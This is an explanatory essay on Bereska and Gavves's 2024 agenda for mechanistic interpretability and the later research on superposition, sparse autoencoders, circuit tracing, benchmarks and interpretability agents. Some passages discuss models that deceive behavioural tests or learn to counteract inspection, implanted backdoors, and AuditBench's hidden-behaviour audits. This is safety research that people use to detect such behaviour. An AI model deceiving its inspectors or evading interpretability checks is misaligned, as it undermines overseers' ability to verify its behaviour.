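# Leonard Bereska's research agenda for mechanistic interpretability and what became of it

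## The 2024 review and its four requests

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation produces a neural network's behaviour by examining the network's internals. A network acquires its abilities as training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, so its developers never write down the procedure it follows. They can measure how often its answers are right, but a test score doesn't show how the network reached those answers or what it will do with inputs unlike those in the test. AI safety researchers worry about this gap because a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test.

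In 2024, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves of the University of Amsterdam reviewed the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They covered its concepts, methods and relevance to safety, and closed with an agenda for future research. They posted a first version in April and a revised one in August, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review the same year. The acknowledgements are in the first person singular, which suggests that Bereska, then a doctoral candidate, did most of the writing, but the agenda appeared under both names.

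### A layer with two neurons

A network processes its input in layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron outputs a number, its activation, and the activations of one layer together form a vector. In an imaginary network that handles short texts, a layer with only two neurons outputs (1, 0) for a text about cats and (0, 1) for a text about cars. Each neuron stands for one concept, so anyone who knows which concept each neuron stands for can tell from the vector what the text is about.

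The network may also need to register that a text requires a French word, and it could do so with (0.7, 0.7). Cats, cars and French are features, the basic units of what the network represents, and the layer now has three of them but only two neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, as they do here. The first neuron has become polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts (cats and French). Representing more features than there are neurons, using overlapping directions, is called superposition. It causes interference. A later layer that checks the first neuron for cats will read 0.7 from a text that requires a French word but has no cat in it. This interference is tolerable if the features rarely occur together. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a space with that many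 dimensions has room for many almost perpendicular directions, so each overlap can be small.

Bereska and Gavves want features to be indivisible, and their glossary makes this precise with a definition from Engels and colleagues (2024). A feature is reducible if some transformation splits it into parts *a* and *b* whose joint distribution is either a product, *p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)*, so that the parts vary independently, or a weighted mixture of two distributions, one of which has fewer dimensions. Anything that cannot be split in either way counts as a feature. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and cannot be split in these ways, so a feature in this sense need not be a single direction. The review also defines features more loosely, as what a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough of them.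 The two definitions agree for cats and cars, but it is less clear that they agree for the circle.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network, which rewrites a layer's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It first computes a list of coefficients, *h = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b)*, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then rebuilds the vector as *x′ = Σ h<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>*, where the *f<sub>i</sub>* are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

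*|x − x′|² + α|h|₁*,

the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. In the two-neuron layer, the vector (0.7, 0.7) has two perfect reconstructions: French with coefficient 1, or cats and cars with 0.7 each. The first costs 1 in the penalty and the second 1.4, so training pushes the autoencoder towards French. That is the right answer here, but only because the example assumes that few features are active at once. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the dictionary matches what the network itself uses.

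Features work together in circuits. If the features for cats and for French both feed a feature in the next layer that makes the word *chat* more likely, the three features and the weights connecting them form a circuit. Researchers test such explanations with activation patching. They run the network on "the French word for cat" and save a layer's activations, then run it on "the French word for car" and overwrite that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from *voiture* to *chat*, the layer carries information that decides between the two words. Patching in this direction shows what is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Copying from the car run into the cat run shows what is necessary for it, and the two results can differ when the network has a backup route.

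### What stood in the way

By 2024 researchers had used such tools to trace, for example, how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right person's name to complete a sentence. Bereska and Gavves use the seventh section of their review to explain why such successes had not produced an understanding of large models.

One reason was the habit of presenting a few convincing examples without a systematic evaluation. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) had already called cherry-picking harmful and pervasive in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, and asked researchers to test their methods on randomly or adversarially chosen tasks. Stephen Casper of MIT, a co-author of the survey, returned to the problem in a series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He compared the images at the head of an influential 2017 paper, each made to excite a particular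 neuron as strongly as possible, with typical images of the same kind from a deep layer, and found the typical ones much harder to read. He also looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and found four. In his judgement, none of them evaluated its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling. The sample is small, but he did not choose the papers for their faults. He was more concerned that a field that rewards best-case results will produce methods that do well in the best case, while safety depends on the average and worst cases.

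Many of the convincing examples also came from toy models, small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. Bereska and Gavves call this "streetlight interpretability", Casper's phrase, after the man who looks for his keys where the light is. Casper argued that such tasks give researchers an unrealistic advantage. Researchers can write a program for modular addition themselves, so they can easily guess what the network might be doing, but people use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Some of his readers objected that toy problems have led to useful theories in many sciences. He agreed but said that the toy work should at some point produce competitive engineering tools, and that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction.

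This dispute depends largely on whether the mechanisms of small networks recur in large ones. The review's evidence is mixed. Networks trained on the same task tend to reach analogous solutions, but their specific features and circuits can differ between training runs. Careful study of a small model may therefore help researchers decide what to look for in a large one, but they can't assume they will find the same features and circuits there.

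Labour was another obstacle. Experts had spent many hours explaining how networks perform very simple tasks, and Bereska and Gavves judge that manual analysis quickly becomes infeasible as models grow. They add that human judgements of what a neuron does are subjective and inconsistent, so hiring more experts would not fully solve the problem. Räuker and colleagues had proposed that machines should generate explanations and people should screen them. One reader of Casper's posts suggested aiming for hours of human work that stay constant as a network grows, or rise only with the logarithm of its size.

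When an experimenter removes one component of a network, others can also take over some of its work, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect in 2023. An experimenter who sees little change may conclude that the component did nothing, even if it was important in the intact network. This threatens any method that treats a circuit as fixed. Bereska and Gavves see a related difficulty outside the network, because a model that interacts with the world both adapts to its surroundings and alters them, and an analysis done before its release will miss both changes.

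The last difficulty is the most speculative. Training might produce models whose internals mislead the people who inspect them, either as a by-product of optimisation or because the model has learned to predict and counteract particular methods of analysis. Bereska and Gavves base this risk on theoretical arguments, not an observed case. But their practical point does not depend on it, since the methods of 2024 often failed even on models that nobody had optimised to resist them.

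### The four requests

The agenda is in the review's eighth and last section. Its first request is that researchers clarify their concepts by adopting the established vocabulary of machine learning and drawing on neighbouring fields, such as causal representation learning, program synthesis and the study of adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs altered slightly to make it fail). Researchers are also asked to test the field's own assumptions, above all the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis. Bereska studied the superposition hypothesis himself in 2025.

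Under the heading of standards, Bereska and Gavves ask researchers to put AI systems' robustness ahead of their capabilities and to examine their worst-case performance. They also ask for metrics, benchmarks and testbeds (models whose internal algorithm is known in advance), along with four kinds of test for a proposed explanation.

Their request for scaling covers bigger models, harder tasks, more complete explanations and general theories that hold across models. It also includes automating the search for circuits and the extraction of features from the largest models.

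Finally, they ask the field to expand its scope beyond finished language models. They want researchers to study how structures form during training, to combine the study of single neurons with top-down analysis, and to cover image models, models that combine images with text, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

These requests do not correspond one to one with the difficulties. Benchmarks address cherry-picked results, and automation addresses the shortage of expert hours. The emphasis on worst cases and the suggestion that researchers practise on backdoors (hidden behaviours deliberately implanted in a model) address models that might defeat inspection, but in a more general way. No request specifically addresses the hydra effect, although it undermines the removal experiments that much circuit analysis relies on.

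### Earlier and later lists

Few of the requests were new in 2024, and Bereska and Gavves cite their sources. Räuker and colleagues had ended their survey by calling for methods that scale, efficient use of human effort, rigorous benchmarks, and closer ties with research on robustness, modularity and network compression. They favoured benchmarks that hide a flaw in a model and measure whether a tool helps a person find it. Casper and his colleagues had run a test of this kind by early 2023, a year before the review appeared, with nine methods and twelve implanted flaws. Even with the better methods, people found the right answer less than half of the time on average.

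The review also draws on Casper for details. He had complained that the safety community used "polysemanticity" and "superposition" for what other researchers had long studied as entanglement, and the review opens its agenda with much the same complaint. He had likened the search for mechanisms to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and the review cites several of the same works on extracting decision trees and programs from networks. Its four tests for explanations build on three uses he had proposed for judging interpretability tools: predicting what a model will do on new inputs, controlling it through edits, and replacing it with a simpler program.

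Bereska and Gavves are in places more careful than Casper, their source. Casper had called detecting deception and detecting implanted backdoors almost identical technical problems. Bereska and Gavves recommend practising on backdoors, but warn that a backdoor usually changes a model's behaviour at once, while deception can be gradual and at first entirely internal.

The review was also one of several lists of open problems. Neel Nanda's talk for newcomers to the field, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, advertised his own sequence of 200 such problems. A longer and more institutional agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), appeared in the same journal as the review in September 2025. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, prepared it on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. It has authors from MIT, Northeastern University,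 King's College London and several companies and non-profit groups, including Casper. Besides better concepts and methods, it covers the choice of goals for interpretability and the field's dealings with society, which the 2024 agenda barely touches.

Because so many of the lists overlap, later work that matches a request in the review is weak evidence that the review prompted it. Some of the work was already under way. Where they call for testbeds, Bereska and Gavves cite two new collections of small models with known circuits, both from 2024. They describe scaling sparse autoencoders to the most advanced models as critical, but elsewhere in the review they cite work from the same year that had applied sparse autoencoders to a state-of-the-art model. A later paper on either subject could have built on those projects, or on the older lists, even if its authors never read the review.

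A stronger case for influence needs either a citation tied to the particular request or an author in common. Bereska's own work meets the second condition most easily. He lists two items from the agenda among his research interests: the link between interpretability and adversarial robustness, and building sparse Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations) as testbeds for interpretability methods.

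## Clarifying concepts and setting standards of evidence

Bereska and Gavves begin their call for clearer concepts with vocabulary. They argue that using established terms, such as "distributed representations" for concepts that many neurons encode jointly, would attract contributions from outside the field.

Later work shows that polysemanticity and superposition also need to be distinguished. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores one feature along each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. It adopts a stricter definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson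 and colleagues, 2026). Features are in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder (a function that reads the features' values back from the activation vector) recovers all of them to within a chosen tolerance.

How much of a feature can be recovered from a neuron depends heavily on the decoder. Suppose features A and B each occur independently with probability *p*, and one neuron stores A − B, so a positive value means A and a negative value means B. A decoder that uses ReLU recovers both features correctly unless they occur together and cancel out. It explains *1 − p/(1 − p)* of each feature's variance, which is 89% when *p* is 0.1 and 99% when *p* is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. A researcher who tries only linear decoders could therefore conclude that a feature is missing when a later layer can easily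 recover it.

Shi and colleagues also draw on compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. If *k* features are active at once, a single linear decoder that handles every combination needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as *k²*. The optimisation methods of compressed sensing need a width that grows only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The agenda asked for this kind of borrowing, although the link between superposition and compressed sensing predates the agenda.

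### Are features directions?

The agenda also includes looking for evidence against the field's own hypotheses, such as linearity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions from the strong claim that all of them do. The strong claim has counterexamples, but the weak claim has good support. Researchers can detect many concepts with linear decoders, and can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

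Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Moving round the month circle corresponds to moving through the year. A dictionary with a separate direction for each month could rebuild the activations well, but it would leave out the order of the months, which is presumably what makes the circle useful.

Prieto and colleagues showed how such a circle can arise. They trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of text. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages, and the network arranged the months in a circle, with seasonal words near the matching months. The presence of "December" therefore helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Some interference was useful here, whereas the standard account of superposition treats it as noise that a network has to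 keep small and filter out. Related words clustered most clearly when the compressed layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. Each word still has its own direction, so the circle is compatible with a weak form of linearity, but it undermines the picture of features as unrelated directions.

The superposition hypothesis is better established in toy models than in large ones. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but they can arise without superposition when features are rotated relative to the neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed that they can occur even in networks with enough neurons to represent every feature separately. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and they still consider the hypothesis unproven for large language models.

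### Bereska's measure of superposition

Testing the hypothesis in a real network requires a way to measure superposition without knowing the features in advance. Bereska proposed developing one in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which he self-published in the same month as the revised review. The first of its four planned experiments was to measure superposition and test whether it correlates with vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues carried out much of that plan in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). Bereska developed the theory and ran all but one of the paper's experiments, so this result came directly from his agenda.

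The method starts by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer and running it on many inputs. For each item in the dictionary, the researchers add up its coefficients over all inputs and divide by the total for the whole dictionary. This gives the item's share, *p<sub>i</sub>*. They then compute the entropy of the shares, *H(p) = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>*, and from it the number of effective features,

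*F = e<sup>H(p)</sup>*.

The measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons, *N*. If four features have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28 and *F* is about 3.6, so the ratio in a layer with two neurons is about 1.8. Four equal shares would give an *F* of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give an *F* of about 1.2, so rare or weak features add little to *F*.

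Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but the formula does not include the angles between directions. A ratio above 1 implies that some of the dictionary's directions overlap, because a layer has room for only *N* perpendicular ones. Some directions may still overlap when the ratio is below 1.

The researchers first tried the measure on 100 toy models, each of which squeezed 20 known features through five neurons. The values computed through sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' own weights. An older measure, based on the size of the weights, failed when applied to the autoencoders, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct ones were between 1 and 4. A high correlation shows that the new measure ranks models well, but it would be just as high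 if every count were double the correct value.

Another worry was that a bigger dictionary would always yield more features. On a task that combines several small logic problems, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew, as long as the penalty on the coefficients was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating the count as an absolute number.

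They then used the measure to study dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout encourages networks to spread each feature over several neurons, which makes neurons more polysemantic. Yet it reduced the number of effective features by up to half. The researchers suggest that the redundant copies take up space other features would have used. If so, polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls, which is another reason to distinguish the two terms.

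Tzifa-Kratira ran the experiment on grokking, the sudden move from memorising training examples to solving new ones. She trained a network to add numbers modulo 53, and the feature count fell sharply just as the network began to generalise. Bereska and colleagues interpret this as the network replacing a memorised table with a compact rule. The timing is consistent with this interpretation, and the count also correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, an independent measure of a model's complexity. But the experiment covered only one small network on one task, and the team describes all of these applications as preliminary.

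### Superposition and adversarial robustness

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that superposition could explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. If a hundred features each overlap with the feature for cats by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for cats. Ordinary inputs rarely push so many features in the same direction, but an attacker can choose an input that does. On this theory, adversarial training, which trains a network on such attacks to make it resist them, should reduce superposition.

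In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found support for the idea. In toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons, making features rarer increased superposition and generally made the models easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, lowering the number of features per neuron. In ResNet18, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks exploit interference.

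Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the number of classes and the size of the network. They trained networks of different sizes on three sets of small images, varying the number of classes and the strength of the attacks used in training. With only two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. They conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it have to prune features.

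The two studies may conflict less than their titles suggest. A toy model that has to fit 100 features into 20 neurons is short of capacity by design, and ResNet-18 plausibly is too when it has to tell apart ImageNet's thousand classes. Bereska and colleagues also find a reduction when capacity is scarce. But in their own ResNet-18 experiments on the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, early layers lost up to half their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many, a difference that a single figure for the whole network would hide.

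Neither study can settle the causal question, because neither varies superposition directly in a realistic network. Both also measure superposition indirectly. Autoencoder error might fall for other reasons, and the entropy count might change because the autoencoder fits a robust network differently. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has shown how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

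Bereska and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Spurious dictionary items can inflate the feature count, and poor reconstruction can lower it. The measure assumes that features are linear and contribute independently, which the circle of months contradicts, and it misses features spread over several layers. Some of their results also conflict with their explanation. In some networks, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them, and two-class networks occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones.

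### Four tests and the models to try them on

In the second part of the agenda, Bereska and Gavves ask for better evidence that an explanation is correct. They list four tests but don't set a threshold for passing any of them. In the earlier example, a circuit combines features for cats and for French to produce the word *chat*.

1. Unfamiliar inputs: the explanation should still predict the model's answer when the request for a French word comes in an unusual form, such as a poem.
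2. Edits: if the circuit depends on the feature for French, removing that feature should stop the model from answering *chat*.
3. Simpler parts: the researcher replaces one component with a simple program that does what the explanation attributes to it, and checks that the model still works.
4. The whole circuit: the researcher puts the hypothesised circuit in place of the original components and checks how much of the behaviour survives.

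These tests catch different mistakes. For instance, a circuit may pass the fourth test on familiar sentences but fail the first if the model uses a different mechanism for unusual ones. Bereska and Gavves also warn that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

Researchers can't be sure an explanation is right even when it passes a set of good tests, because nobody knows the true algorithm of an ordinary network. Testbeds are meant to solve this. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program.

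Bereska and colleagues had hoped to use Tracr to check their measure at various levels of superposition. They compiled programs that reverse and sort short sequences, then compressed the resulting networks into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. Compression raised its ratio of effective features to dimensions from about 0.3 towards 1, but never above it. Further compression made the network lose features and then stop working. The sorting network showed the same pattern, with about 10 effective features. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, whereas superposition works only if few are active at once.

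This is a problem for the call for testbeds. A method could recover compiled programs perfectly and still fail on a language model because it was never tested on superposition. The result covers only two programs and depends on the measure used, so it doesn't show that all compiled models have this weakness. But anyone building a testbed now has a reason to check that it contains the difficulty the method is supposed to overcome.

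### Benchmarks and simple baselines

Researchers have also built benchmarks on ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025, with four tasks and five models. One track scores circuit-finding methods by how faithfully their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. The other scores methods for locating a causal variable, an intermediate quantity the model computes on the way to its answer. On the second track, a supervised method did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

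AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published the same year, compares ways of detecting a concept in a model and of steering the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that altered its internals. For detection, sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique, which uses the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept.

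Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that people had been choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out that some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. This answers the complaint about steering fairly well, but a user still needs to know which features to discard.

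Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary matches the network's own features. The same doubt applies to any measure built on such a dictionary, including the entropy count. Shi and colleagues still find the features useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, which does not require the dictionary to match the network's own features.

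### A common framework

Two years after the review, Barez and colleagues describe the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem. Part of the reason is that researchers judge each method by its own measure. They score sparse autoencoders on reconstruction, circuits on how much behaviour they recover, and steering methods on how far they change the output, even though people use all three to steer models. Barez and colleagues also find that researchers still select favourable examples, omit simple baselines and underreport how much results vary between runs. They worry that the field rewards persuasive explanations over ones that are faithful to the model.

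Their remedy is to assess every method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of performance that survives when reconstructions replace activations |
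| Stability | Does the finding survive irrelevant changes? | Agreement between random seeds or between paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Loss of performance when a researcher disables them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Barez and colleagues use two measures of causal validity. Necessity is the fraction of its normal performance that a model loses without the circuit, and sufficiency is the fraction it keeps with only the circuit active. If a model normally scores 0.9, falls to 0.3 without the circuit and reaches 0.72 with the circuit alone, necessity is about 0.67 and sufficiency is 0.8. They recommend comparing both numbers with those for random sets of components of the same size. Because of the hydra effect, a circuit with a good backup can score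 low on necessity and high on sufficiency.

The framework covers much of what the four tests were meant to measure and adds two criteria, stability and usefulness to people. Barez and colleagues call it a starting point. They concede that other formulas may suit some cases better, that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary, and that a method can do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning. Human studies are slow and expensive, and running the full set of evaluations may cost too much for large-scale work.

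## Scaling to large models and automating the work

Researchers can explain small networks thoroughly but large ones only partially. In the scaling part of their agenda, Bereska and Gavves want explanations of large models that are complete enough to rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception. They consider automation crucial to this.

But they warn that AI development could outpace training, because systems that can analyse networks might also use what they find to improve themselves. They also warn that the tools could become so complex that people can no longer follow the explanations.

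### Features from a commercial model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already begun to scale up sparse autoencoders, one of the steps the review calls for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared in May 2024, a month after the review's first version, but their team had prioritized scaling since the previous autumn. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

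Larger dictionaries also had a higher share of dead items, which Templeton and colleagues defined as items that were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). The share rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working items. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number of features found at over 30 million, which seems to include the dead ones. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured the model's computations.

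### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed Anthropic's method for finding the steps in between. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model.

The method begins with a substitute model. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of these blocks from their input, using only a few active features at a time. The transcoder's features replace a step of the computation, unlike those of a sparse autoencoder. It is "cross-layer" because each feature can contribute to the output of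 its own layer and every later one, which makes the resulting circuits shorter.

The researchers replaced the original blocks of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder for that model. On prompts that the original got right without being very confident, the substitute chose the same next token in 50% of cases. To study one prompt more closely, the researchers add the remaining errors back in and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The substitute then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

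The next step is a graph of influences. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

*a<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s→t</sub>*,

the activation of *s* times the strength of its connection to *t*. With the attention patterns fixed, the total input to *t* is the sum of these influences.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the influences and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *M* is the resulting matrix, *M²* contains the influence along paths of two steps, *M³* along paths of three, and the total is

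*M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)<sup>−1</sup> − I*.

Researchers keep the nodes with the most total influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, because none of the automatic grouping methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this labour.

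*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

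The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the intervention fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to Sacramento. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they disturbed the substitute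 and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs show what information attention moved and where, but not why, and nobody can interpret the error terms. They warn that in safety work the method is quite likely to miss the computation that matters.

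A team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) nevertheless replicated and extended the work. But training the transcoders for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of graphics-processor hours, according to Barez and colleagues.

The review's concern about complexity also applies here, since a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The Anthropic team had to build software to explore these graphs. With practice, they could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within two hours. People can still follow these explanations, but only with training and after others have simplified them.

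### From single prompts to general principles

Each graph describes one prompt, but Bereska and Gavves asked for principles that hold across prompts and models. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find the circuits behind many prompts at once by reading the connections between features from the transcoder's weights. Many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice.

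The approach worked better when the researchers considered only features active on simple additions. For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 this account suggests. Nikankin and colleagues had independently found that language models add by combining several rules of thumb. It is therefore plausible that language models generally add this way, although the unexpected 91 means the details are incomplete.

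Networks trained on group operations are a harder test of whether such principles last. A group is a set of actions that can follow one another, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. The network receives two shuffles and is trained to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. These networks are tiny and the mathematics of groups is well understood, so researchers can examine them far more thoroughly than a commercial model.

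Even so, researchers have revised the explanation twice, as Barez and colleagues recount. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks use group representations, which turn each action into a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining actions. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this was incomplete and proposed an explanation based on cosets, a particular kind of subset of a group, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them.

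The first two explanations also came from careful work and had evidence behind them, though the last one builds on them and the sequence could be seen as ordinary scientific progress. Barez and colleagues conclude that several explanations can fit all the available observations, so a mechanistic finding is only the best account so far. If that is true of a network this small, an explanation of a language model needs at least as much caution.

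### Interpretability agents

The first attempts to automate interpretation with language models followed a fixed procedure. In the one Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. Another model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

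An interpretability agent is a language model that also decides which experiment to run next. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system of this kind called CHIVE, which explains odd behaviour by editing prompts. One investigation began with a mistake by Google's model Gemma-3-27B. A user's script contained this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min`

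Called with 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9.

- **Question:** why does Gemma get the range wrong?
- **Hypothesis:** the names "max" and "min" mislead it, because they suggest the limits of a range.
- **Experiment:** the agent renames them "a" and "b" and samples 30 new answers. The error falls from 26 answers in 30 to 1.
- **Revision:** the agent tries other names. "Upper" and "lower" also trigger the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppress it, so the explanation covers names that suggest a range and not just the original two.

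An investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars, after which a separate model judges how well they support the explanation. This agent does not examine Gemma's internals, so it explains what triggers the mistake but not how the network computes it. An agent with internal tools could also investigate the computation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an agent studies a model with a hidden gender bias. It first checks whether gender can be read from a direction in the activations, then alters the activations along that direction to test whether the model uses the information.

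*AuditBench* (2026) measures whether tools that examine a model's internals help an agent find behaviours that researchers have hidden in the model. The agent receives one extra tool at a time, and its score is the share of cases in which it identifies the hidden behaviour. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in a group of models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents. They made little difference in models that had learned it from example conversations. For some of those models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools tested than with its default abilities. The agent did best with tools that work only with the model's text, when it had extra support in using them.

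Karvonen and colleagues then tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had implanted. A predictor agent read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. CHIVE had already run the edits, so the researchers knew the answers. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points.

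The agent could consult one of three tools. The first listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder. The second, an activation oracle, was a model trained to answer questions about activations. The third described activations in ordinary language. The agent did no better with any of these tools than an agent that saw only the conversation. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools.

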